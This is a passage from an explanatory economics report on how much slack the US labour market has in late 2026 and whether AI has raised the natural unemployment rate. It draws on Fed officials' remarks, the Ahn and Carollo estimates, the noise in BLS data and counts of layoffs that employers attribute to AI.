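| Growth in average hourly pay over the year | 3.0% |

*Involuntary part-time work* is slack among people who have a job. If each of the 4.5 million people in this group wanted another 15 hours a week, the extra hours would equal the work of 1.7 million full-time workers. A firm that cuts its staff's hours because AI does some of their work would add to the group without adding to unemployment. The group shrank by 384,000 in November, more than reversing a rise in October, so there is no sign of a steady increase.

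The *people who want a job but aren't counted as unemployed* could join the labour force if prospects improved, but many of them aren't close to doing so. Only 1.5 million of the 5.5 million were available for work and had looked for a job in the past year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a broader unemployment rate, known as U-6, that includes those 1.5 million and the involuntary part-time workers. The rounded figures put it at about 7.5 percent:

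(6.9 + 1.5 + 4.5) ÷ (170.5 + 1.5) = 12.9 ÷ 172.0

Long-term unemployment is harder to interpret because the 1.9 million people who have searched for 27 weeks or more are available for work but may do little to hold down pay if employers are reluctant to consider them. Leaving them out lowers the unemployment rate to 2.9 percent. When they make up a large share of the unemployed, the economy can therefore have less usable slack than the headline rate suggests, even though those people are having a very hard time.

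*Vacancies* measure employers' demand for workers directly. There were 7.7 million in October and 7.1 million unemployed people, or about 1.1 vacancies each. In spring 2022, when employers were desperate for staff, there were about two. The Fed compares the number of available jobs with the number of available workers, which comes to the same thing:

(employed + vacancies) − (employed + unemployed) = vacancies − unemployed

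In October, the demand for workers slightly exceeded the supply, by about 600,000. But employers can leave a job advertised online without being in a hurry to fill it, and the low hiring rate suggests that many aren't.

*Pay growth* is useful because it reflects how hard employers are competing for workers. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent in the year to November, and the employment cost index, a broader measure that includes benefits, rose by 3.3 percent in the year to June. To see whether pay is pushing up prices, economists subtract productivity growth, since a worker who produces 2 percent more can earn 2 percent more without raising the cost of each unit. Productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, and subtracting that from the rise in the index means labour costs per unit are growing by about 1.2 percent a year. Even if productivity growth fell to its pre-pandemic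 rate of 1.5 percent, they would grow by 1.8 percent, which is still compatible with the 2 percent inflation target.

Economists drew opposite conclusions from the November jobs report. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" and said the economy was at or very near full employment. In his view, employers can't add many jobs because most people who want to work already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the same report "shockingly weak", pointing to the lack of hiring and the slowest pay growth in more than five years.

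Pay growth has slowed, but it should be speeding up if employers are competing ever harder for a shrinking supply of workers, as Weinberg argues. The shrinkage he describes also comes mostly from January's new population estimates. Long is right that inflation has wiped out workers' pay rises, since pay rose by 3.0 percent and prices by 3.7 percent. But that does not by itself show that there is slack, because tariffs and oil prices can reduce the buying power of wages even when there is none.

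In September, Federal Reserve Chairman Warsh said unemployment claims were at levels "consistent with full employment" (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). But claims are a poor measure of weak hiring. Using broader evidence that month, the Fed's staff described the labour market as stable, with some signs of gradual tightening.

The evidence suggests that the economy is close to full employment but not past it. Pay is growing slowly, so unemployment is probably not far below the natural rate. Unemployment is also falling, and there are more vacancies than unemployed people, so there is probably not a large amount of slack either. There may still be some, because in late 2019 unemployment was about 3.5 percent and inflation was below 2 percent. If the economy could sustain 3.5 percent again, about 850,000 more people could be working.

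### What a tight labour market does for displaced workers

The amount of slack matters a great deal to someone who has just lost a job. If 30 percent of unemployed people find work each month, about 12 percent of those who start searching today will still be searching in six months. If only 20 percent find work each month, 26 percent will. (This again assumes that everyone has the same chance.)

A shortage of workers also makes employers less choosy. Over the year to November, the overall unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point, but the rate fell from 8.2 to 6.4 percent among Black workers and from 6.8 to 5.0 percent among people aged 25 and over without a high school diploma. Estimates for small groups are noisy, but people who have the most trouble finding work often gain the most when unemployment falls.

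People who keep their jobs can also gain. Suppose AI makes a claims handler twice as productive. If three other insurers are hiring, the handler can ask for a raise and leave if the employer refuses. If none are hiring, the employer can keep the whole gain.

In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer (2024) argue that technology has had little to do with the slow growth of most workers' pay in recent decades. They blame policy choices that strengthened employers, including the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. They see improving workers' bargaining position as the best way to protect them from AI, and policies aimed at the technology itself as largely a distraction.

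One objection is that bargaining power can't preserve demand for a skill that a machine now supplies. The inventory clerks Autor and Thompson studied lost pay after computers took over the expert part of their job. A stronger union might have protected the clerks' pay for a while, but higher pay would have given employers more reason to automate the rest of the job. Bivens and Zipperer's argument is more convincing about how firms and workers divide the gains from AI than about whether a particular occupation survives.

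In a low-hire, low-fire market, low unemployment also gives workers less bargaining power than it usually would. Workers can credibly threaten to leave only if someone else would hire them, and hiring is slow even though unemployment is 4.0 percent. The Fed can't simply keep stimulating the economy until hiring recovers, because that could push inflation up further when prices are already rising faster than pay.

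### How wrong can the benchmarks be?

Judging slack requires an estimate of what the economy can sustain, and such estimates have often been badly wrong. Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, who write Money and Banking, examined estimates of the output gap, the percentage by which actual output is above or below the most the economy can sustainably produce. For each of 111 quarters since 1993, they compared the first estimate with today's.

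The two differed by 1.2 percentage points on average. In 21 quarters the first estimate had the wrong sign, so officials would have seen slack when the economy was overheating, or the reverse.

Economists often assume that a two-point output gap corresponds to roughly a one-point gap in unemployment. By that rule, an error of 1.2 points in output corresponds to an error of 0.6 points in the natural rate, or about a million people. An error of 0.6 points is three times the difference between November's unemployment rate and the policymakers' median estimate, so nobody can say with confidence whether the economy is above or below full employment.

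The errors also run in the same direction for years, so waiting a few months for better data wouldn't have solved the problem. From 2002 to 2014, every initial estimate was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average. For the next five years, the estimates were too optimistic. From 2021 through the surge in inflation, they again showed slack, although Cecchetti and Schoenholtz say the economy was probably producing more than it could sustain.

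The 1970s are the best-known example. In 1999 the economist Athanasios Orphanides argued that a mistake of this kind was the main underlying cause of that decade's high inflation. Policymakers hadn't noticed that growth in the economy's productive capacity had slowed, so they thought there was slack and kept interest rates too low.

Orphanides proposed that central banks respond to *changes* in the economy instead, since early estimates of the change in the output gap were about ten times more accurate than estimates of its level. The *Monetary Policy Report* includes a rule of this type:

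*R* = last quarter's rate + 0.5 × (*π* − 2) − change in unemployment over the past year

With core inflation at 3.2 percent and unemployment down by half a point, this rule raises interest rates by 1.1 points, 0.6 for inflation and 0.5 for the fall in unemployment. The case for higher rates in late 2026 therefore doesn't depend on knowing the natural rate. However, research suggests that this rule often makes employment and inflation more volatile than the Taylor or balanced-approach rule would.

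Cecchetti and Schoenholtz warn that AI could lead the Fed to set interest rates too low or too high. If AI disappoints after the investment boom, officials may overestimate what the economy can produce and keep rates too low, as in the 1970s. If AI raises productivity growth faster than officials realise, they may mistake healthy growth for overheating and raise rates too far. Some people would then lose their jobs because of the Fed's mistake, but it would be easy to blame AI, which would be spreading at the same time.

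## Has AI raised the unemployment rate that counts as full employment?

AI may have raised the unemployment rate that counts as full employment, known as the natural rate, by about 0.2 percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, by Ahn and Carollo (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimates that the natural rate has risen by that much since late 2022. In November's labour force, 0.2 points is about 340,000 people. Most of the rise comes from people in AI-exposed occupations, who now take longer to find a job. If the estimate is right, the Fed can't get those people into work by cutting interest rates without adding to inflation.

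### How AI could raise the natural rate

Suppose total spending is strong and employers want as many workers as before, but fewer bookkeepers and more electricians. A bookkeeper needs years of training to become an electrician. In the meantime, jobs for electricians stay vacant and bookkeepers keep looking for work. If the Fed cuts interest rates, builders start more projects and bid against each other for the few electricians. That raises pay and prices but does little for the bookkeepers. Their unemployment is *structural*, meaning it comes from a mismatch between workers and jobs, and more spending would not cure it.

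This can happen without additional layoffs. Suppose unemployment in the flow model starts at 4.0 percent, and demand then shifts away from occupations that employ a tenth of the labour force, reducing the job-finding rate there from 30 to 20 percent. Unemployment in those occupations rises to 5.9 percent, which raises the national rate to 4.2 percent.

The size of the effect depends on how fast demand shifts. If people spend 40 years in an occupation, about 2.5 percent of them retire each year, so the occupation can shrink at that pace without anyone having to leave it early. The number of accounting clerks fell by only about 1 percent a year between 1980 and 2018, while computers took over their routine tasks. If AI cut demand for an occupation by 10 percent a year, retirement would account for only a quarter of the decline. The natural rate would stay higher until the other workers had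 found something else to do.

### Who takes longer to find work?

Ahn and Carollo used the household survey from 2012 to May 2026. They scored each person on the AI exposure of their occupation, using Eloundou's ratings, and on AI adoption in their industry, based on the share of online job advertisements that list AI or machine learning skills. They scored adoption by industry because the people who install AI are often not the people it replaces. For example, a firm might hire software engineers to build a chatbot that does the work of its customer service staff.

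Splitting people at the average of each score produces four groups. The flow rates below are monthly averages since 2012, and the last column covers the period from the end of 2022 to May 2026:

| Exposure and adoption | Share of labour force | Separation rate | Job-finding rate | Change in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high (software developers, accountants, lawyers) | 24% | 0.7% | 22.9% | just under +1 point |
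| High exposure, low adoption (hospital nurses, construction managers) | 27% | 0.8% | 26.4% | about +0.5 |
| Low exposure, high adoption (car assembly workers) | 6% | 1.5% | 25.3% | slightly down |
| Both low (cooks, carpenters, schoolteachers) | 43% | 1.8% | 28.5% | +0.4 |

People in the first group rarely lose their jobs, but those who do search for longer. Since late 2022, the group's job-finding rate has fallen more than any other group's, while separation rates have changed by similar amounts in all four groups. In a small set of occupations where AI could speed up more than three quarters of the work, such as programming and data entry, the unemployment rate rose by 1.4 percentage points.

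An ordinary slowdown usually does the opposite, raising unemployment more among cooks and construction labourers than among accountants. Ahn and Carollo therefore think something specific to AI-exposed work is responsible.

Vacancy data support the same conclusion. The official figures count vacancies by industry, so they were divided among occupations in proportion to online job advertisements. Since 2023, highly exposed occupations have had fewer vacancies per unemployed person than before the pandemic, while less exposed occupations have roughly returned to their pre-pandemic level. Highly exposed workers have also become less likely to change employers.

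The household survey asks people who are still with the same employer whether their work activities have changed since the previous month. From about 2025, the share answering yes rose faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others. Employers seem to be reorganizing the work of their existing staff and hiring fewer new people.

### The mismatch estimate

The first of the two estimates starts with each unemployed person's chance of finding a job. Using data from 2023 onwards, Ahn and Carollo estimated how that chance varies with AI exposure, AI adoption, age, sex, education and the number of vacancies per unemployed person in the occupation. People in the group with high AI exposure and high AI adoption were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a job in a given month than otherwise similar people in the group where both were low.

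They then predicted every unemployed person's chance of finding a job in each month, once with the AI scores and once without, and measured how widely the predictions were spread. The standard deviation grew by about 0.8 percentage points after November 2022 when the scores were included, but hardly changed when they were left out. The spread in people's predicted chances of losing a job didn't widen in the same way.

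To turn this into unemployment, they used a 1987 model by the economists Richard Jackman and Stephen Roper, which compares where unemployed people are looking with where the vacancies are. Suppose there are 100 unemployed people and 100 vacancies:

| | Unemployed people | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 60 | 40 |
| Care work | 40 | 60 |

Twenty office workers would have to switch to care work for the two columns to match, so the model counts 20 of the 100 as structurally unemployed. In symbols, *Uᵢ* and *Vᵢ* are unemployed people and vacancies in occupation *i*, and *U* and *V* are the totals:

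structural unemployment = ½ × the sum of |*Uᵢ* − (*U* ÷ *V*) × *Vᵢ*|

Ahn and Carollo rewrote this in terms of job-finding rates. They assumed that when vacancies per unemployed person rise by 1 percent, the job-finding rate rises by *α* percent. A gap in job-finding rates between two occupations then implies a gap in vacancies. If *α* is small, job finding responds only weakly to vacancies, so the same gap in job finding implies a larger mismatch. With a further approximation that treats the job-finding rates as following a bell curve, the formula becomes:

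rise in structural unemployment = *u* ÷ (*α* × *f* × √(2π)) × rise in the spread

They set the unemployment rate *u* at 4 percent and the job-finding rate *f* at 0.3, and preferred an *α* of 0.3, which recent research supports:

4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 × 2.507) × 0.008 = 0.14 percentage points

With an *α* of 0.5, the result is 0.09 points.

These figures are probably too high, because the formula counts people who are looking in the wrong place whether or not that is why they are unemployed. Some of the 20 office workers would find office jobs anyway, and some would still be searching if they switched to care. If *α* is 0.3 and vacancies stay the same, moving all 20 to care would raise total hiring by only 1.7 percent and lower unemployment by about two people.

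The link to AI is also less direct than it looks. Ahn and Carollo estimated the effect of the AI scores once and applied it to every month, so the part of the spread that comes from AI can grow only if unemployed people's scores move further apart. They did, because job advertisements asking for AI skills became much more common in some industries than in others. If those industries were slow to hire for another reason, Ahn and Carollo would still have attributed the wider spread to AI.

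### The trend estimate

For the second estimate, which doesn't rely on a theory of mismatch, Ahn and Carollo split each of the four groups' monthly job-finding and separation rates into a slow-moving trend, a business cycle and random noise. They leave out March 2020 to December 2021 because the pandemic would have distorted the trend. They then put the trends for the two rates into the flow formula to get the unemployment rate each group would have without the business cycle.

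In the group with high exposure and high adoption, the average separation rate is 0.7 percent and the average job-finding rate is 22.9 percent, so the formula gives an unemployment rate of 3.0 percent. If the job-finding rate falls to 19.5 percent, the formula gives 3.5 percent. The group makes up 24 percent of the labour force, so that half-point rise would add 0.12 percentage points to the national rate.

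Weighted together, the four groups' trend rates rose by about 0.2 points between December 2022 and mid-2026. To see where the rise came from, Ahn and Carollo froze one group after another at its 2022 level and recalculated the total:

| Group | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|
| High exposure, high adoption | 0.12 points |
| High exposure, low adoption | 0.05 |
| Low exposure, high adoption | close to zero |
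| Low exposure, low adoption | 0.05 |

Even by this estimate, AI doesn't account for the whole 0.2 points. Ahn and Carollo suggest that the last group's contribution reflects things like higher immigration, since newcomers often need time to find suitable work. The two highly exposed groups contribute the remaining 0.17 points, or about 290,000 people.

The mismatch estimate of 0.14 points is close to this, but the agreement is weaker confirmation because both methods use the same survey, the same AI scores and the same fall in job finding among highly exposed workers. If something other than AI caused that fall, both estimates are wrong.

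### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Ahn and Carollo describe the uncertainty as considerable, and they interpret their results as a risk that the natural rate has risen, not as a precise measurement. The statistical ranges around each group's trend are wide even at the 68 percent level, a lower standard than the usual 95 percent.

One source of uncertainty is the length of the business cycle, which Ahn and Carollo set at three years. Hiring in exposed occupations has been weak since 2023, and a slump that long can look like a change in the trend. If hiring recovers over the next two years, the same method could show that part of the rise was temporary. The trend is also only a stand-in for the natural rate. Economists usually estimate the natural rate from how inflation responds to unemployment, but Ahn and Carollo avoided this because recent inflation has been hard to interpret.

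People without a previous occupation, most of whom are new to the labour force, also affect the comparison. They have no AI scores of their own, but they account for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in the national unemployment rate between November 2022 and May 2026. When the researchers gave them estimated scores, the rise in unemployment in the least exposed occupations went from 0.4 to 0.9 points. That is still smaller than the rise in the most exposed occupations, but the contrast is much weaker.

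Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are rival explanations here too, since the industries with high adoption scores include software and banking. Ahn and Carollo tried to remove such effects by controlling for vacancies per unemployed person in each occupation. But they found no clear relationship between this ratio and job finding, so the control may not remove much of them.

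They also checked whether remote work could explain the pattern, and found that AI exposure and adoption were still associated with slower job finding after accounting for telework. This result is hard to rely on, however, because in the same calculation telework raised the chance of finding a job by 73 percentage points, far too much to be a real effect. That estimate is probably so large because only people who already have a job can report working from home.

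Employers may also have hired less because they didn't know what AI would soon be able to do or where the economy was heading. A firm that expects to learn within a year whether it needs ten accountants or five has good reason to delay hiring. Hiring that was weak for this reason would recover as employers became less uncertain, without anyone having to retrain.

In the first half of 2026, job finding, moves between employers and vacancies per unemployed person all recovered somewhat among workers with high AI exposure and high adoption. Vacancies in finance and professional services also rose in October. A true mismatch should take longer to clear, so these signs of recovery suggest that at least part of the 0.2 points was temporary. AI's true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.17 points.

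### Two ways to misread a rise in unemployment

A 0.2-point increase in the natural rate makes little difference to interest rates by itself. If policymakers' median estimate of the natural rate, 4.2 percent, doesn't yet allow for AI, the true figure would be 4.4 percent, and the balanced-approach rule would give an interest rate 0.4 points higher. But estimates of the natural rate are often wrong by more than 0.2 points for other reasons.

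A larger increase would be a serious problem for the Fed, as Governor Lisa Cook explained in February 2026 in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026). AI could keep the economy growing strongly while pushing people out of their jobs, she said, and in such a boom "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". Rate cuts might then be unable to reduce unemployment without raising inflation. She thought education and training policies might be better suited to the problem because they can help the affected workers directly.

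Suppose unemployment rises by one point while inflation stays the same. The balanced-approach rule calls for a two-point cut if the whole increase is slack, but for no cut at all if the natural rate has risen by a point as well. The Fed could make either of two mistakes:

| | The Fed cuts rates | The Fed doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| **The rise is slack** | Unemployment comes back down | People stay out of work for no good reason |
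| **The rise is structural** | Inflation goes up, with little gain in jobs | Unemployment stays high until workers change occupation |

Policymakers underestimated the natural rate of unemployment in the 1970s and thought the economy had slack when it didn't. In 2010 they overestimated it, putting it well above the unemployment rate that the economy reached in 2019 without high inflation.

Vacancies and pay can help somewhat to distinguish a slump from a mismatch. In a slump, vacancies fall and pay growth slows almost everywhere, whereas in a mismatch, vacancies stay high and pay rises quickly in occupations short of workers. But Governor Michael Barr warned that policymakers may struggle to distinguish them as events unfold, and that some parts of the labour market could change structurally while others don't (Barr, 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the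 Economy?*).

The Fed faced a mild version of this problem that same month. Governor Christopher Waller, speaking the day before Cook at the same conference, worried about weak demand for workers. In *Labor Market Data*, Waller (2026) pointed out that employers had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, and he expected revisions to show a loss. He had voted for a rate cut in January and thought another could be right in March if the next jobs figures were poor.

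The Fed didn't cut interest rates. Unemployment has since fallen and inflation has risen, so waiting looks like the better choice, although much of that inflation came from tariffs and energy costs. Slow growth in the labour force explains part of the weak hiring that worried Waller, so policymakers have to consider it as well as slack and mismatch.

AI may also raise the neutral interest rate, because firms are borrowing to build data centres and households that expect higher pay may save less. Barr had already raised his estimate of the neutral rate slightly because of faster productivity growth, and expected the AI boom would not be a reason to lower rates. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson made a similar point in November, as Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Cook noted that the effect could later reverse if AI shifts income towards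 rich households, which tend to save more of it.

### What Fed officials think could happen

Barr and Fed chairman Warsh have each described three possible futures. Warsh presented his on 16 November 2026 at a conference in San Francisco, where he spoke of "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Rugaber explains that an executive order from President Trump requires federal agencies to use the term. The term covers ordinary AI tools, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people.

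The table combines Barr's scenarios with Warsh's, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes at length:

| | Barr, February 2026 | Warsh, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI succeeds and workers adapt** | Unemployment may rise somewhat for a while, because some people lack the skills for the new jobs | The economy stays close to full employment |
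| **AI succeeds and displaces many people** | A "jobless boom", with widespread unemployment at first and lower participation later | Growth is strong, but unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment |
| **AI disappoints** | Few jobs disappear because of AI, but the financial system comes under strain | Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more noticeably |

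In Barr's jobless boom scenario, the unemployment rate would eventually understate the damage. A large share of the population would be unable to find any work and would stop looking, so the survey would no longer count them as unemployed. Barr thought the evidence so far best fitted gradual adoption, and he expected any disruption to be fairly short, though painful.

In Warsh's second scenario, unemployment is above the level consistent with full employment, whereas Cook warns that this level itself could rise. The difference matters for interest rates because rate cuts can help when unemployment is above that level and there is slack. But Warsh also mentioned labour-market frictions, which would raise the full-employment level, so his scenario could involve both.

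The third scenario may be the worst for unemployment in the short run, even though AI takes the fewest jobs in it. That unemployment would mostly be slack, which the Fed knows how to reduce. Warsh called all three scenarios illustrations, not forecasts, and said the staff had probably not drawn up the most accurate one (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

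Waller is more sceptical of the darker predictions. In February, a report on the risks of AI by a little-known firm, Citrini Research, unsettled the stock market. Waller said the report overstated the effect on jobs, as Curran (2026) describes in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. "AI is a tool," he said. "It's not going to replace us as human beings." This is an argument against the jobless boom, but the natural rate could still rise slightly if AI leaves some people with skills that fewer employers want, even if it replaces nobody completely.

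### The Productivity and Jobs Task Force

The San Francisco conference was part of the work of a task force on productivity and jobs, one of five the Fed announced in June 2026. The task force's leaders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who is on leave to work at Anthropic. Warsh has asked the task forces for recommendations by the end of the year but has said that some may be late (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*).

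The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) produced more opinions and company anecdotes than research. Its agenda lists a speech, three panels and a closing conversation, but no papers. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive. Erik Wexler, head of the health system Providence, said software for transcribing appointments saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Each example concerns particular jobs at one organisation, and neither shows whether employment changed.

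Andreessen argued that AI will change the economy less than either optimists or pessimists expect, because regulation and weak competition will keep it from changing health care, education and housing very much. That would limit both job losses and productivity growth. He invests in technology companies, so he has an interest in looser regulation. But his argument fits the low use of AI among medical secretaries, whose employers worry about privacy and errors.

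If Andreessen is right, total employment would be less at risk, but the natural rate of unemployment might still rise. Jobs would disappear in fields that change quickly, such as software and media, and remain in fields that often require a licence or a specialised degree. Health care and social assistance already accounted for nearly 125,000 of the 130,000 jobs that employers initially reported adding in January 2026, according to Waller. A laid-off programmer would need years of training to become a nurse, even if many hospitals were hiring.

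## What can aggregate data show about AI, and what can they miss?

Aggregate data, such as total employment and the national unemployment rate, already rule out that AI has put people out of work fast enough to raise American unemployment by several percentage points. An increase of three points would be about 5.1 million people. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so if AI had added three points, the rate without AI would have been 1.0 percent. The lowest monthly rate since 1948 was 2.5 percent, in 1953. Some displaced workers may have stopped looking for jobs, which means they aren't counted as unemployed, but falling participation has lowered the rate by at most about 0.3 points over the past year.

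An effect of one or two tenths of a percentage point on the unemployment rate is much harder to rule out than a larger one. Studies of young workers and occupations exposed to AI are consistent with an effect of that size, but it is too small to find in the national figures. Those figures are noisy because they come from samples, and nobody knows what they would have been without AI.

### How precise are the monthly figures?

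One tenth of a percentage point in the unemployment rate is about 170,000 people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a monthly change must be about 0.21 points, or 360,000 people, for statisticians to be 90 percent confident that it is real. Only two monthly changes from January 2024 to March 2026 were that large, and November's drop from 4.1 to 4.0 percent was not one of them.

Changes over several months are more informative. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends looking for a move of at least 0.3 points over three months. The table applies both thresholds to Goldman's forecast that AI will displace 15 million workers. It uses the flow model from earlier, with a job search of 3.3 months, and gives the rise in the unemployment rate in percentage points:

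| | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement over ten years (125,000 a month) | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Displacement over two years (625,000 a month) | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Rise needed to stand out from the noise | 0.21 | 0.3 |

The fast scenario would show up in the unemployment rate almost at once. The slow scenario could raise the rate by its full effect of about a quarter of a percentage point without ever producing a statistically significant monthly or three-month rise. Goldman estimates that AI's current effect is even smaller, at roughly 0.03 points.

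The survey has also become slightly less precise because fewer households answer it. The response rate fell from 73.7 percent in February 2022 to 67.4 percent in June 2025. The St. Louis Fed found that, over the same period, the monthly change in the unemployment rate needed for statistical significance rose from 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points.

An effect limited to certain workers is easier to see in figures for those workers than in the national rate. If AI raised unemployment by two points in industries that employ a twentieth of the labour force, the national rate would rise by only 0.1 points. But figures for smaller groups are noisier. The unemployment rate for people without a high school diploma was 4.3 percent in September 2026, 5.8 percent in October and 5.0 percent in November, and their prospects probably did not change that much in two months. Even for a group as large as people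 with at least a bachelor's degree, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* gives a margin of about 0.2 points on either side of a 2.8 percent rate.

The unemployment record is also missing October 2025. A government shutdown kept interviewers from conducting the household survey that month, and for the first time the Labor Department published no monthly unemployment rate, according to The Washington Times (2025). Economists therefore can't calculate the monthly changes for October and November 2025, or the change over the year to October 2026. The November 2025 rate is also slightly less precise than usual, with a standard error 1.06 times the normal size, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had to change how it weighted the survey answers.

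The payroll figures also have a wide margin of error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* puts the margin for a monthly change at about 122,000 jobs either way, again with 90 percent confidence. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, so the true change was probably between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000. Every estimate of breakeven job growth in the previous sections lies within that range, so one month's figure can't show whether employers are hiring enough people to keep unemployment steady.

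Payroll estimates also change as more employers send in their numbers. In early December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs added in September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000. The 57,000-job cut is about four to six times the number of jobs Goldman thinks the economy was losing to AI each month in mid-2026.

Once a year, statisticians correct the payroll survey using tax records that cover nearly all employers. For March 2025, the survey had overcounted jobs by 861,000, or 0.5 percent, compared with an average error of 0.2 percent over the previous ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If that error built up evenly over a year, the survey overstated monthly job growth by about 72,000. The preliminary estimate for March 2026 is a much smaller overcount of 79,000, according to the American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*.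 Statisticians have not yet checked the months since March 2026 against the tax records.

### What would unemployment have been without AI?

Perfectly precise figures would still leave a harder problem. AI's effect on unemployment is the difference between two rates:

AI's effect = actual unemployment rate − rate without AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics can measure the actual unemployment rate, but not what it would have been without AI. If the bureau publishes a rate of 4.0 percent and the rate without AI would have been 3.8 percent, then AI has raised unemployment by 0.2 points. If the rate without AI would have been 4.3 percent, AI has lowered it by 0.3 points, perhaps through the construction of data centres.

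To estimate what the unemployment rate would have been without AI, an economist would have to account for everything else that changed, including interest rates, tariffs, immigration and cutbacks at firms that overhired during the pandemic. If the economist could estimate each of these four effects to within 0.3 percentage points, and the errors were independent, the remainder attributed to AI would be uncertain by about 0.6 points (√(4 × 0.3²)), several times the effect the economist was looking for.

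Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations removes some but not all of these influences because, as Brookings points out, the two groups may also differ in how much they depend on immigrants or suffer from tariffs. AI could also change unemployment without replacing any work. It could help people find suitable vacancies sooner, or slow hiring if employers and applicants both automate their side of the process and have to work out new ways of choosing each other.

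Other countries might seem to provide the missing comparison, since ChatGPT reached most rich countries at about the same time. In the three years after its release in November 2022, unemployment rose from 3.6 to 4.5 percent in the United States and from just under 4 to just over 5 percent in the United Kingdom. In the euro area it edged down, from about 6.7 to about 6.3 percent. (The definitions differ slightly, so the changes are more comparable than the levels.)

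Unemployment trends in Britain, the euro area and the United States are not evidence of what AI did, because other things also affected jobs. Someone could conclude from Britain alone that AI destroys jobs, or from the euro area alone that it creates them. But Britain also raised employers' payroll taxes in April 2025, and each economy had its own mix of energy costs, interest rates and government spending. American unemployment rose by 0.9 points in those three years and then fell by half a point in the fourth, when AI was more capable and more firms were using it.

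### How many layoffs do employers blame on AI?

Some employers give AI as the reason for a layoff, so it is tempting to add up what they say. Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, as Lichtenberg reports. That is about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off or dismissed 1.6 million people in October 2026, and if that was a typical month, the share blamed on AI is

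208,000 ÷ (42 months × 1.6 million) = 0.3 percent

With a job search of 3.3 months, 5,000 layoffs a month would raise the unemployment rate by 0.01 points.

The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI is erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, a record, and for 1,265 in October. The drop does not mean that AI became less able to replace workers. A few large companies can dominate a month's announcements, and executives may also have changed which explanations they favour. Employers have now attributed more of 2026's cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI.

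AI accounted for 38,579 of the roughly 96,000 job cuts announced in May, or about 40 percent. But the 96,000 total is only about 6 percent of the number of people employers lay off in an ordinary month. Most layoffs never appear in an announcement that a research firm could count.

The count may be too high because AI can be a convenient excuse. Brookings notes that a chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Investors also keep asking companies how they will save money with AI, which gives executives another reason to mention it. In other cases, AI contributes to layoffs without taking over anyone's work. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said in April that "the money for those roles is" going to AI, whether or not it is replacing individual jobs. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for chips has cut jobs because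 of AI, but those jobs might return if it stopped buying chips.

Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts the layoff claims for a different reason. He cites the analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI work 90 minutes more per day than those who don't. If AI made more work for people, employers would be unlikely to need fewer of them because of it. But the busiest employees may be the most likely to try AI, so the comparison doesn't show that AI lengthened anyone's workday.

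There are also good reasons to think the count is too low. It includes only cuts that a company announced and explicitly blamed on AI. A firm can shrink a department without an announcement by not replacing people who leave, and a small firm that lets one bookkeeper go won't announce it either.

Layoff data miss freelancers who lose work, because a client who stops sending work to an illustrator hasn't laid anyone off. The illustrator may not count as unemployed either, because people count as employed in the household survey if they did any work in their own business during the survey week. This gap could matter because Goldman lists graphic design among the fields where AI is holding down employment.

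Goldman's modelling suggests the undercount is the larger problem. In June the bank estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs. That estimate includes jobs that employers never created, but it depends on the bank's assumptions about how those industries would otherwise have grown. Even if actual layoffs were ten times the number counted, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate, assuming the same length of job search.

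### Would rapid AI progress show up in the unemployment rate?

Many people expect unemployment to reveal how fast AI is advancing. Economists mostly don't, according to a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with a record of unusual accuracy ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public to predict the economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030:

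- With **slow** progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- With **moderate** progress, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With **rapid** progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent.

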